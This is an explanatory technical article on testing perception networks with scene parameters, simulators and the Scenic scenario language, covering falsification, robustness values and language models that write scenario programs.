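# Testing and Verifying Perception Components with Scene Parameters and Scenario Languages

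## Why perception is tested through scene parameters instead of pixels

A perception component turns an automated system's sensor data into a statement about the surroundings, for example a camera image into "there is a car 20 metres ahead". In most current systems the component is a neural network. Self-driving cars, drones and factory robots depend on such components, and a mistake in one can make the system brake too late or not at all, so engineers want to know beforehand when a component will fail. One family of methods describes the scene in front of the sensor with a few interpretable quantities, such as the position of a car, the time of day or the amount of rain. These quantities are called scene parameters, or semantic features in many papers. A simulator turns the description into an image, and the engineer checks the component's output against the description. This approach grew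 out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that states mathematically what a program should do and tries to prove that the program does it.

### The missing formula

A formal proof starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property that the system should have. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a program called the verifier takes these three inputs and reports whether the system has the property. If it doesn't, the verifier typically also returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property.

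Safety properties are easy to write for some neural networks. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are meaningful quantities, such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so a safety property can be written as a set of inequalities relating those inputs to the output commands. But the inputs from a camera image are brightness values, and nobody knows a formula over them that holds for images with a pedestrian and fails for all others. A later version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Seshia and colleagues, calls a formal definition of each type of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

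Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that defining pedestrians in terms of pixels is circular, because anyone who could read their number and positions off the pixels without error would already have solved the perception problem. The formula that is missing for pedestrians does exist for the obstacles in their toy example. There, an obstacle is a single white pixel in a small black-and-white picture, and a network must order a change of direction whenever an obstacle lies in the lower half. The formula is "some pixel in the lower half equals 1", which works because the obstacle is nothing more than a pixel.

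There are also far too many possible images to test. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) considers an automatic emergency braking system that should always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle ahead. Its camera produces images of 1000 × 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, so there are 256^(1000×600×3) possible images, a number with about 4.3 million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera on a road will ever record. The road scenes studied in the paper can be described with only three numbers.

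Researchers have tried other ways around the missing formula. Much of the verification work settled for properties such as local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given image leave the output unchanged. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) notes that this property needs no description of a set of images. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to recognise, say, stop signs and using its output as the definition, which is then only as good as that network. Most formal approaches to vision-based systems reduce perception to a simple error probability or a noise parameter, according to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the whole vehicle instead of the component, for instance by requiring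 a minimum distance from any object, which involves no pixels. To test the vehicle against that requirement, someone still has to supply images and know what they contain.

### The claim over scenes

Scene parameters answer both needs, in four steps.

1. Choose the parameters and their ranges. All combinations together form the semantic feature space S, and one combination is a scene s.
2. Render the scene. The renderer g is the simulator seen as a function, and it turns s into sensor data x = g(s).
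3. Take the correct label from s. Whoever placed the car at 20 metres knows that the car is at 20 metres.
4. State the claim. With f for the perception component and φ for the specification, the condition that the output must meet, it reads:

> for every s in S, φ(s, f(g(s))) holds.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues state the claim in essentially this form and include the simulator in the formula. For a component that estimates a distance, φ can be a tolerance. In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) required a network's estimate of the distance to a lane marking to be within 0.25 metres of the true value.

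The renderer g is software, and its output depends on what its programmers included and left out. Because g is part of the claim, "pedestrian" means whatever this simulator draws when a user places a pedestrian, and a result obtained with one simulator may not hold for another. In the 2019 toy example, g is a Python script that sets pixels to white. Serrano and colleagues used a small neural network trained to draw lane markings, so that a proof could include the renderer. A full driving simulator is much harder to write as a formula, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left that for later.

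People choose S by deciding which quantities vary and between which limits. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), which concerns synthetic images of industrial objects, the user sets a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. The 2017 braking example has three parameters, while Girard-Satabin and colleagues think that a realistic driving simulator might need thousands or millions. A claim about "every s in S" covers all scenes within the chosen limits, but no others.

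Checking φ also requires a label. People label real photographs slowly and make mistakes, whereas a rendered image gets its label from the scene. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* describes a pipeline that writes out object masks, depth maps and a record of poses, lighting and camera settings with each picture. The rendered labels are exact, but they can require the component to report things the image doesn't show. If a lorry completely hides a pedestrian in s, the image is identical to one of the same street without the pedestrian, so f gives the same output for both and can't be right about both. Likewise, if g(s) = g(s′) and φ allows a numerical error of ε, the claim can hold for both scenes only if their true values lie within 2ε of each other. φ must therefore exclude scenes whose images don't contain enough information for a correct answer, or the search will return failures that no better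 network could fix.

### One car, three numbers

Dreossi and colleagues' 2017 example uses pictures of one car on a two-lane highway through a desert. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each picture: the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera and the image's brightness. S is therefore the unit cube. At (0, 0, 0) the car is on the left, close by and in dim light. At (1, 0, 0) it has moved to the right, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in bright light. Every scene contains a car, so the label is always "car" and φ only requires the classifier to report one.

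They rendered 1,000 points of the cube, as many as a 10 × 10 × 10 grid would have, and ran two image classifiers on them, AlexNet and Inception-v3. Inception-v3 missed fewer cars. AlexNet did well when the car was clearly in one of the lanes and worse when it was in the middle of the road, and the researchers suspected that its training data had included too few cars in that position. Inception-v3 had one isolated failure among scenes it classified correctly, at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), where the car was towards the left, almost as close as the range allows, in medium light. Both networks are long out of date, but the isolated failure still matters because one that narrow could just as well have fallen between the thousand samples.

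That triple of numbers is a counterexample that an engineer can read. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the VerifAI search toolkit, gives a more detailed one. A simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to begin changing lanes once that distance fell below 15 metres. The search varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car. It found a scene where the broken-down vehicle was orange and the network did not detect the cones in front of it, so the car began the lane change too late and crashed. An engineer who sees "orange" in the list of values can guess that the colour caused the failure and test this by changing only the colour. A program can also use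 the list without anyone looking at the picture, which Serrano and colleagues consider an advantage of such counterexamples.

Pixel perturbations are the better-known way to make a network fail, but they don't show which kinds of images the network gets right. An attacker takes an image x and looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) is wrong. A network is locally robust at x if no δ up to some size ε changes its output. The method can assume that the correct label stays the same only because δ is small, so a guarantee of local robustness covers only near copies of one image. Moving a car half a metre to the left alters thousands of pixels, many of them by a lot, so the new image is far outside any such ε. Yet this change happens on every road, and the correct answer still follows from the scene parameters s. In his lecture slides, Seshia lists three questions about pixel changes: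 whether they can occur in the environment, what to do about large pixel changes that produce an equivalent input, and how a wrong output affects the system around the network. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) illustrate the third with two cars that Inception-v3 missed. One was too far away to be a hazard, but the other was close and slightly on the wrong side of the road, so missing it could lead to a collision. They accept that arbitrary pixel changes deserve attention where security is a concern, but argue that design and analysis should give priority to changes in the scene.

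### Testing, falsification and verification

*Testing* means running the component on a finite number of scenes and counting the errors, which shows how it performed on those scenes. If the scenes are drawn at random from a scenario, which is a probability distribution over scenes, testing can also estimate how often the component fails under that distribution, but it can give no more than a statistical bound.

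*Falsification* is a directed search for a scene that violates the specification. An algorithm called the sampler picks the next scene to simulate, often using earlier results. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every s in S, but a search that finds none does not prove the claim, however long it runs. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect a proof of correctness for the systems they studied, which can include parts whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

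*Verification* is a proof that no scene in a stated set violates the specification. Such a proof covers infinitely many scenes at once, which no number of simulations can do. Serrano and colleagues divided a range of distances and viewing angles into 400 cells, and for each cell their method can return a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion. Their images were 16 × 16 pixels, far smaller than the 1000 × 600 images in the braking example. According to Stanford AI Lab's overview of safety validation, methods that use knowledge of a system's design can give high confidence but do not scale to the large networks used in practice, while black-box methods scale to those networks but give no formal guarantees.

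The literature does not separate these terms as neatly. Seshia and colleagues count best-effort simulation searches for violations of a formal specification as "formal verification", and mention that these are also called "semi-formal". The VerifAI paper likewise uses the term simulation-based verification, though VerifAI outputs a set of failing runs, never a proof. *Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes a clearer distinction. It groups falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities as sampling methods, and covers formal methods after them.

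### Where the approach came from

Most of the early work came from the University of California, Berkeley. The first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* described the difficulties of verifying AI in 2016. Compositional falsification, which followed in 2017, divides the search between the perception component and the rest of the vehicle. The 2018 paper on semantic adversarial learning made the general case for searching over meaningful changes. *Scenic* (Fremont and Yue, 2018) presented a language in which a short program defines a distribution over scenes, and VerifAI combined Scenic with search algorithms in 2019. CAMUS, also from 2019, came from a French group that wanted proofs instead of the search used in the Berkeley tools.

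Researchers still use this approach, and no longer only for cars. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes at writing Scenic programs for the driving simulator CARLA. The visual-reasoning benchmark *HumanPhys* (2026) includes frames rendered in the 3D program Blender with exactly one of 27 lamps switched on. The lamp is never in view, so a model has to infer its path from shading and shadows. The correct answer comes from the scene file.

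Such a result is useful outside the simulator only to the extent that the simulated data are realistic and represent the cases the component will meet. In the formula, g must resemble the world closely enough that f does on a rendered image what it would do on a camera image of the same scene, and S must contain the scenes that matter. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, who set out both conditions, recall a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly automated car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. If the designers of a test had varied neither the colour of trucks nor the brightness of the sky, that scene would have been outside S, and the claim could have been true for every s in S despite the crash.

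## How a scenario language defines a distribution over scenes

In the desert-highway example, every point of the unit cube gave a sensible picture, but this is no longer true once a scene holds several objects. Fremont and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper on Scenic that if someone draws the positions and headings of 12 cars independently and uniformly, some cars will stand sideways on the road and others will overlap. A tester needs a way to write down which combinations make sense and how likely each should be. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language built for this. A Scenic program may contain random choices, and its meaning is the probability distribution over the scenes s that result from running it. This distribution is the scenario P.

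Scenic produces a list of objects with their positions, headings and other properties, and a simulator renders them as images. To connect a new simulator, a developer writes a small library that defines the object types and the map, plus an interface that converts scenes into the simulator's input format. Fremont and colleagues did their main experiments in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and also connected Scenic to the robotics simulator Webots, the driving simulator CARLA and the flight simulator X-Plane.

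### Five lines for a half-hidden car

Car detectors have trouble when one car partly covers another. The 2019 paper includes a short program that describes such scenes. It is shown here in the syntax of the current version, Scenic 3, with the variables renamed and without the first line, which loads the library for the simulator.

```
swing = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = new Car with roadDeviation swing
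near = new Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(swing)
shift = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
new Car beyond near by (shift, Range(4, 10)), with roadDeviation resample(swing)
```

The first line draws one angle between −10 and 10 degrees. The variable holds that single number, not the distribution, so two cars that both used `swing` would always deviate from the road by the same angle. Later lines therefore use `resample(swing)`, which draws a fresh value.

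The second line creates the ego object, the car that carries the camera. Every program must have an ego object. The line doesn't specify a position, so the car gets the default from the library's `Car` class, a uniformly random point on the road. The default heading is the direction of traffic at that point, and `roadDeviation` turns the car away from it by the angle drawn earlier.

In the third line, `visible` places a second car at a random point that the ego car can see. The fourth line picks left or right with equal probability and a distance between 1.25 and 2.75 metres.

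The last line hides a third car behind the second, as seen from the camera. `beyond` sets up a local coordinate system at the nearer car, oriented along the line of sight. If e and c are the positions of the ego car and the nearer car, u is the unit vector from e to c, and w is the unit vector pointing to the right of u, then the third car stands at

> c + shift · w + d · u, with d between 4 and 10 metres.

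The third car is always further away than the second and a little to one side, wherever the first two are. The tester doesn't have to do the trigonometry.

The program defines a distribution over nine geometric quantities: two positions with two coordinates each, three angles, the sideways shift and the distance d. The Grand Theft Auto V library also gives each car one of 13 models with equal probability and a colour drawn from statistics of real cars, and it gives the scene a time of day and one of 14 kinds of weather. These defaults are part of P even though they don't appear in the tester's five lines. Rain was less likely than sunshine by default, and Fremont and colleagues suspected that this had left one of their training sets with too few rainy nights.

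### Specifiers and the order of evaluation

Phrases such as `visible`, `beyond near by …` and `with roadDeviation …` are called specifiers. Formally, a specifier is a function that takes the values of some properties of an object and returns the values of others. Some specifiers need no input, while others depend on each other in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, if a car is half a metre to the left of the curb, that distance is measured from the car's right edge, so the position of its centre depends on its width, which depends on its model. In an ordinary programming language, the tester would randomly choose the model, look up its width and then calculate the position, but in Scenic the specifiers can come in any order.

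Scenic uses a dependency graph to decide the order in which it evaluates specifiers. It first assigns each property exactly one specifier, preferring one that sets the property explicitly, then one that sets it optionally, then the class default. For instance, `on road` sets a position and optionally a heading along the road, so adding `facing 20 deg` overrides the heading without a conflict. Scenic then draws an edge from each specifier to those that need its result, sorts the graph so that every specifier comes after the ones it depends on, and evaluates them in that order. It reports an error if two specifiers explicitly set the same property or if the graph contains a cycle. For example, `Car left of 0 @ 0, facing roadDirection`, which uses the older notation for coordinates, creates a cycle. Scenic needs the car's heading to place it to the left of a bare point, but it needs the car's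 position to find the heading, which is the traffic direction there.

Scenic measures angles from north by default, so `facing Range(-5, 5) deg` means within five degrees of north, which is rarely what a tester wants on a winding road. With `relative to roadDirection` added, Scenic measures the angle from the direction of traffic at the car's position.

### Discarding runs

Scenic applies three requirements unless the tester switches them off: every object must lie inside the workspace, no two objects may intersect, and the ego object must be able to see every other object. The second keeps the two cars ahead from overlapping, which the five lines themselves do not prevent. The tester can add more requirements with `require`, for instance that an oncoming car faces roughly towards the camera.

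Fremont and colleagues define the meaning of a program by imagining an interpreter that executes it line by line and makes the random choices as it goes. Each possible run then has a probability, or a probability density where the choices are continuous. The interpreter throws away every run that violates a requirement, and the definition rescales the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add up to one. If P₀ is the distribution before any requirement applies and v is the probability under P₀ that a scene satisfies all of them, the scenario is

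> P(s) = P₀(s) / v if s satisfies every requirement, and 0 otherwise.

The rescaling also changes quantities that no requirement mentions. Suppose that both cars ahead are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide and stand in line with the camera's view. They overlap if their centres are less than 4.5 metres apart lengthwise and less than 1.8 metres apart sideways. Scenic discards a little over a third of the scenes with d below 4.5 metres because the sideways shift is too small. As a result, the distances in the finished scenes are not uniform between 4 and 10, even though the program specifies `Range(4, 10)`. Requirements can distort the choice of place in the same way, because Scenic discards a larger share of the scenes on a stretch of road where the third car would often land on the pavement than on a wide stretch. A failure rate measured on such a set of scenes therefore refers to P, not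 to the ranges written in the program.

Unlike most probabilistic languages, Scenic does not let an `if` or a loop depend on a random value, except in the behaviours described below. The rule remains in the Scenic 3 documentation. For example, a program can't loop over a random number of cars, so Fremont and colleagues wrote four scenarios to cover scenes with one to four cars. The restriction lets the compiler determine which quantities depend on which others before sampling, and it uses this to sample faster.

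### The cost of a valid scene

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws a scene from P₀, checks the requirements, and starts again if one fails. Because each attempt succeeds independently with probability v, the chance that the first success comes at attempt k is (1 − v)^(k−1) · v, and the average number of attempts is 1/v. The method samples exactly from P, but it is slow when v is small, and without a limit it would run forever if no scene could satisfy the requirements. Scenic's documentation gives a default limit of 2,000 attempts per scene. If v is 0.001, the average is 1,000 attempts, and the sampler reaches the limit without finding a valid scene about 14% of the time.

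The way a tester writes a scenario has a large effect on v. Without `beyond`, the five-line program would place the third car at a random point on the road, and a `require` statement would check that it was in the right area behind the second. If that area measures 18 square metres and the map has 10,000 square metres of road, roughly one attempt in 560 would hit it. With `beyond`, every attempt places the car in that area, and the requirements only have to reject overlaps and cars that are off the road.

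Before sampling, Scenic also removes some map positions from which every completion of the scene would violate a requirement. The 2019 paper gives three rules for this pruning. The removed positions have probability zero in P, so pruning raises v without changing P.

- *Containment.* An object's position is uniform in a region R, and the whole object must lie inside a region C, such as the road. If the object's edge is at least r away from its centre in every direction, the centre can't be closer than r to the boundary of C, since otherwise part of the object would stick out. Scenic shrinks C by r and draws only from the part of R inside it. For a car 1.8 metres wide on a road 7 metres wide, this removes about a quarter of the positions.
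- *Orientation.* Two objects must have a certain relative heading and be at most M apart, and the map consists of polygons with one traffic direction each. If the first object lies in polygon P, the second must lie in some polygon with a suitable direction, at most M away. Scenic therefore keeps only those points of P that are within M of a suitable polygon. When the scenario asks for an oncoming car up to 41 metres away, this rule drops a one-way street with no oncoming lane within 41 metres.
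- *Size.* The objects together need a certain width, as three lanes of traffic do. If a polygon is too narrow for all of them, at least one object must be in another polygon, and Scenic keeps only the points of the narrow one that are within M of some other polygon.

Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried produced a scene within several hundred attempts and a few seconds, and that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. They wrote the scenarios themselves, and the densest had around a dozen cars. The probabilities of independent requirements multiply, so if ten cars each land in a permitted place half of the time, the probability that an attempt succeeds is v = 1/1024.

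### The soft requirement and its coin

A tester preparing a training set may want a condition to hold often but not always, such as a car on the right-hand side in at least 90% of the images. Scenic provides the soft requirement `require[p] B` for this. Fremont and colleagues define it as a requirement that Scenic enforces with probability p and otherwise ignores, and they say that B will then hold with probability at least p. Whether that is true depends on when Scenic randomly chooses to enforce or ignore the requirement.

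Suppose p = 0.9 and a condition B is true in 10% of scenes before any requirement applies. If Scenic tosses the coin once for each finished scene, it enforces B in 90% of the scenes by redrawing until B is true. In the other 10%, it accepts the first draw, and B is true in a tenth of those. B therefore holds in 91% of the scenes (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91).

Now suppose Scenic tosses the coin again after each rejection. An attempt succeeds if Scenic enforces B and B is true (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) or if Scenic ignores B (probability 0.1), for a total of 0.19. B is true in all of the first group and a tenth of the second, so the probability that an attempt succeeds with B true is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. B is therefore true in 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%, of finished scenes. Scenic rejects only attempts in which it enforces B, so attempts in which it ignores B are over-represented among the finished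 scenes.

The formal semantics in the appendix of the 2019 paper give 53%. According to its rules, the coin toss is a step of the run like any other, and the definition discards and rescales whole runs, coin included. If q is the share of scenes in which B is true beforehand, these rules give

> q / (q + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

which reaches p only if q is at least p / (1 + p). For p = 0.9 that means B must already hold in 47% of the scenes. Below that, the stated guarantee doesn't follow from the stated rules, though the later journal version by Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeats the guarantee.

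Scenic's implementation seems to take the better approach, with one toss per scene. According to the *Scene Generation* page of the current documentation, the first step in generating a scene is to decide which of the user's requirements apply to that sample. This gives one toss per scene provided that a rejected attempt doesn't go back to the first step. A tester who relies on the share can check it by generating a hundred scenes and counting, which is enough to tell 53% from 91%.

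### Parameters from outside, and behaviour over time

So far, the program has fixed the whole distribution. The journal version lets a tester leave some parameters to an external sampler, normally VerifAI. The function that generates a scene accepts a feedback number, so a near failure in one simulation can influence the sampler's next choice. These parameters can therefore shift during testing from an initial distribution towards values that cause problems. The program then describes only how the rest of the scene varies given the sampler's choices.

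The same version added movement by letting objects have behaviours, which are functions that run alongside the simulation and issue actions such as braking or steering at each time step. One behaviour in the paper makes a car wait until the ego car is within 15 metres and then drive off along its lane. Behaviours can interrupt one another. For example, a car can follow its lane, brake when something comes within 5 metres, and then resume following the lane where it left off. An `if` may depend on a random value inside a behaviour, but not elsewhere, because Scenic draws a behaviour's random values while the simulation runs.

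With movement, a program defines a distribution over pairs of an initial scene and a policy, a rule that maps the history so far to the agents' next actions. The program doesn't determine the trajectories, because the simulator supplies the physics and Scenic treats it as a black box. Requirements over time can therefore take many simulations to satisfy. If a tester requires the ego car to eventually enter the intersection and it doesn't, Scenic has to discard the whole simulation and start again. When one run in twenty qualifies, each usable run takes twenty simulations on average. A fourth pruning rule avoids some of these discarded runs. If a car must reach a region within time T and can't drive faster than S, Scenic drops all starting points more than S · T from the region, for example 50 metres for 5 seconds at 10 metres per second.

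A program can also be built from whole scenarios. For example, it can choose at random between a driver who runs a red light, a jaywalker and a parked car, considering only those possible at the current location. Where the road has no shoulder to park on, the other two each have a probability of one half. How often each event occurs therefore depends on the map as well as the program.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a simple driving agent in CARLA by having it turn right at an intersection while another car ran a red light. The agent had a planner and a controller but no perception component. The simulations varied the crossing car's speed, the distance between the two cars at which the agent's light turned green, and the intersection. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the agent came within 5 metres of the other car in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on the other. These percentages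 depend on the ranges the experimenters chose. The light changed at a distance drawn uniformly between 10 and 30 metres, and in most of the runs where the agent came too close, that distance was between 15 and 25 metres, so a narrower range around 20 would probably have raised the percentages.

### Scenic 3.0

Before version 3, Scenic modeled the world in two dimensions, with every object a rectangle seen from above. This was mostly good enough for driving, but Scenic could not generate a scene with a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because the two rectangles overlap and that counted as a collision. Scenic 3.0 replaced the rectangles with three-dimensional meshes and the single heading angle with yaw, pitch and roll (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023, *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*).

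Some old phrases became ambiguous in the process. An aeroplane `facing toward` a runway could just be turned in the runway's direction, or it could also have its nose pointed down at it, so each meaning now has its own specifier. Some combinations of specifiers that used to be errors now work. For example, a car placed 10 metres ahead of another on a mountain road would cut into the slope if it stayed at the same height, so in Scenic 3 the tester can add `on road`, which moves the calculated position onto the road surface.

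Of the changes in Scenic 3, the new treatment of visibility probably matters most for perception components. Earlier versions checked whether the corners of an object's rectangle lay inside the viewer's field of view and ignored anything in between. If the nearer car in the five-line program were a tall van, it could hide the third car completely, and these versions would still count the third car as visible. The detector would then fail on an image that didn't show the car, as with the pedestrian behind the lorry. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer to the object and accounts for whatever blocks them. The user sets the density of the rays, so a coarse setting can still miss a thin visible strip.

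Vin and colleagues used this for a car that crosses in front of an automated vehicle and stays hidden behind buildings until late. The tester writes

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

and Scenic keeps only simulations in which the crossing car remains out of sight until it is within 75 metres. In earlier uses of Scenic, people had to filter out wrongly labelled images by hand. The word `until` comes from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, which Scenic 3 supports in full; before, testers had only "always" and "eventually". For anything else they had to write a monitor, a small function that watches the simulation and keeps its own notes. Monitors still exist, and Scenic's *Statements Reference* recommends them for properties that the temporal operators can't express.

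In the 2023 paper's other case study, the vacuum cleaner had to clean more than a third of a furnished room within five minutes. The program placed the furniture with some noise and scattered between 0 and 16 toys on the floor. With 25 simulations per setting, performance fell as the number of toys rose, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 11 runs (44%). With so few runs, the true failure rate for this scenario could easily be 30% or 60%, but the decline is clear enough. The precise geometry also slows sampling, because operations on meshes are slow. Vin and colleagues use quick checks for the simple cases, which made sampling between 10 and 1,000 times faster.

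### Other scenario languages

The driving industry has its own scenario languages. The company Foretellix released M-SDL, the Measurable Scenario Description Language, in 2020. It is the predecessor of OpenSCENARIO DSL, a standard of the automotive association ASAM. Like Scenic, M-SDL lets the tester state constraints and combine small scenarios into larger ones. Fremont, Kim and colleagues, who developed Scenic, name three differences. Probability distributions are optional in M-SDL, whereas every Scenic program defines one. Scenic has more convenient ways to describe geometry, such as the line-of-sight placement above. M-SDL is made for road traffic, while people have also used Scenic for aircraft and robots, though this difference hardly matters to a team that works only on cars.

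A set of constraints defines which scenes are allowed, and a tool may pick any of them. This is enough to look for failures, but estimating how often a component fails also requires a distribution over the scenes. Paracosm, another language for testing automated driving, has neither distributions nor declarative constraints, according to the same comparison. OpenSCENARIO serves a different purpose. *David vs. Goliath* describes it as a widely used format for exchanging scenarios, alongside OpenDRIVE for road networks. Scenic's driving library loads road networks from standard formats, so the two approaches can use the same maps.

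### Programs written by language models

Crash reports and traffic regulations describe many scenarios worth testing, but in prose. Since 2024, several groups have used language models to translate such texts into scenario programs. An early system, ScenicNL, translated crash reports from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. According to *David vs. Goliath*, its developers reported that 90% of the programs were syntactically correct. The same overview cites a later comparison on 100 cases, in which ScenicNL produced programs that compiled in about 80% of cases. A prompt with example programs and step-by-step reasoning achieved 90%, but a bare request without examples achieved only 9%, which suggests that the models had little built-in knowledge of Scenic, at least at the time.

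A Scenic program can compile and still yield no scene, because its requirements contradict each other or hold so rarely that the sampler stops before finding one. A fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, also cited in *David vs. Goliath*, reached 99.9% for compilation but only 58.7% for generation. *Text2Scenario* (2025), which has its own scenario language, reports a similar problem. Runtime errors often came from parameter values that were each allowed but contradicted one another. With GPT-4, 87.31% of its scenarios could be executed, against 20.21% with GPT-3.5 and 5.47% with Yi-34B-Chat. Human experts did better than all three, which the paper attributes to their being able to run a script, see it fail and revise it, while the models had one try. Newer models have long since replaced all three, and the spread between them suggests that the figures reflect the abilities of those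 models more than the difficulty of the task.

It is harder to measure whether a program matches the request than whether it runs. The evaluation of the small fine-tuned model compared sequences of behaviours using ROUGE-L, which scores text overlap and can't show whether a car is in the right place. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a stricter check, comparing the model's versions of 50 crash reports with human-written versions, component by component. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) criticises earlier work for not evaluating compilation and meaning thoroughly, and introduces separate measures for the two. It applies them to more than 120 descriptions, some from United Nations vehicle regulations, and claims better results than earlier systems on both.

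*ScenicRules* (2026) presents a benchmark for which a language model drafted programs from collision reports. Most of the programs follow Scenic's structure and syntax, and the remaining mistakes concern complicated spatial relations and behaviours. Such a mistake can be a single word. If a model writes `behind near` instead of `beyond near` in the five-line program, the program still compiles and produces scenes. But `behind` refers to the direction in which the nearer car is facing. If that car is driving away from the camera, the third car is placed between the camera and the nearer car, so it hides the nearer car instead of being hidden by it.

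## Stating what counts as a failure and searching for it

A scenario program supplies scenes, but the tester still has to define which results count as failures. The definition can apply to the component's output or to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and a scene that fails under one kind of definition often passes under the other.

### Judging the component or the whole vehicle

A component-level specification compares the output f(g(s)) with the labels that follow from s. For an object detector, the tester pairs the reported objects with the objects in the scene. A report without a partner is a false positive (FP), an object without a partner is a false negative (FN), and each pair is a true positive (TP). The usual measures are

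> precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

If a scene contains four cars and the detector reports five objects, three of which match, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. A specification could require a recall of at least 0.9 in every scene. Checking a scene takes little compute because it needs only one rendered image and no simulation of what the vehicle does next.

These counts give every mistake the same weight, but testers can weight mistakes differently. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, rendered car interiors and asked models that answer questions about images what was there. A correct answer about the seat belt or a child added 0.10 to the score, and one about a cola can or the driver's mood added 0.05. On random scenes, GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, failed 71.7% of the time when any wrong answer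 counted as a failure, but only 1.8% of the time when a scene had to score 0.8 or below to fail.

A system-level specification is a condition on a whole simulated run. The simulation is a closed loop, in which the component's output affects how the car moves and the car's movement determines the next image. Testers usually write the condition in temporal logic, where G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". For example, G(distance > 2.5 m) requires the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the obstacle throughout the run. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) required at least 5 metres between the centres of the vehicles, so a violation roughly meant a collision or near-collision.

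The margin affects whether a collision counts as a failure. In one experiment, Dreossi and colleagues required the distance between the positions of a car and a cow to stay above zero. Taken literally, a run violates this formula only if the two positions coincide exactly, but the car's bumper would hit the cow well before then.

Dreossi and colleagues designed VerifAI to judge perception through the whole system, because nobody can write a complete specification for the component alone. But a violation by the whole system doesn't necessarily mean that perception failed. A car with flawless perception can still crash if its controller brakes too gently. Perception can also fail without causing a violation, as when a car misses a distant vehicle in several images but still stops in time.

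### The robustness value

A yes-or-no verdict tells a search very little. After a thousand passing runs, the tester doesn't know which of them came closest to failing. The robustness value ρ supplies this information. Dreossi and colleagues use signal temporal logic, a notation for properties of quantities that change over time, which has a rule for every part of a formula:

- The value of "d > c" at a given moment is d − c.
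- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value over the time interval, and F takes the largest.

A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, a negative one means that it violates it, and zero leaves the question open. (The 2017 paper writes comparisons in the form p < 0 and gives them the value p. This has the wrong sign for its own convention, so anyone who implements the definition should use −p.)

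Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, 21.5 metres from a stationary obstacle, and slows by 2 metres per second every second. The specification is G(distance > 5 m).

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 21.5 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Distance − 5 | 16.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest value in the last row is 0.5, so ρ = 0.5 and the car passes the test with a margin of half a metre. If the perception component reports the obstacle a quarter of a second later, the car covers another 2 metres before it brakes and stops at 3.5 metres, which gives ρ = −1.5. A search can use the small margin of 0.5 to choose similar scenes to try next, which it could not do with only the verdict "passed".

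The value becomes harder to interpret when a formula combines quantities with different units. Suppose the tester also wants the car to slow to below 3 metres per second within the first three seconds. Its speed falls from 8 to 2 in that time, so this part has the value 3 − 2 = 1, and the combined formula has the smaller value, 0.5. But that compares half a metre with one metre per second. If the tester had measured the distance in centimetres, its value would be 50 and the combined value would be 1. A common remedy is to divide each quantity by its typical range before combining them.

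### Labels that ask for too much

A specification can easily exclude the pedestrian who is completely behind a lorry, but partial cover is harder to deal with. In the cars that Sorokin and Friedl rendered, the front seats hid part of the luggage in the back, and the models often got it wrong. To say whether that is a failure of the model, the tester needs a precondition:

> if at least a share κ of the object is visible in g(s), then the component must report the object.

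The renderer can measure the visible share by drawing the object once alone and once with everything else, and counting its visible pixels each time. A suitcase that fills 5,000 pixels alone and 400 in the full scene is 8% visible. Choosing κ is still a matter of judgement. If it is too low, the search returns scenes that no network could get right, and if it is too high, the search misses real errors. A scene that doesn't meet the precondition automatically satisfies the specification, so the tester should count such scenes separately from those in which the component performed correctly.

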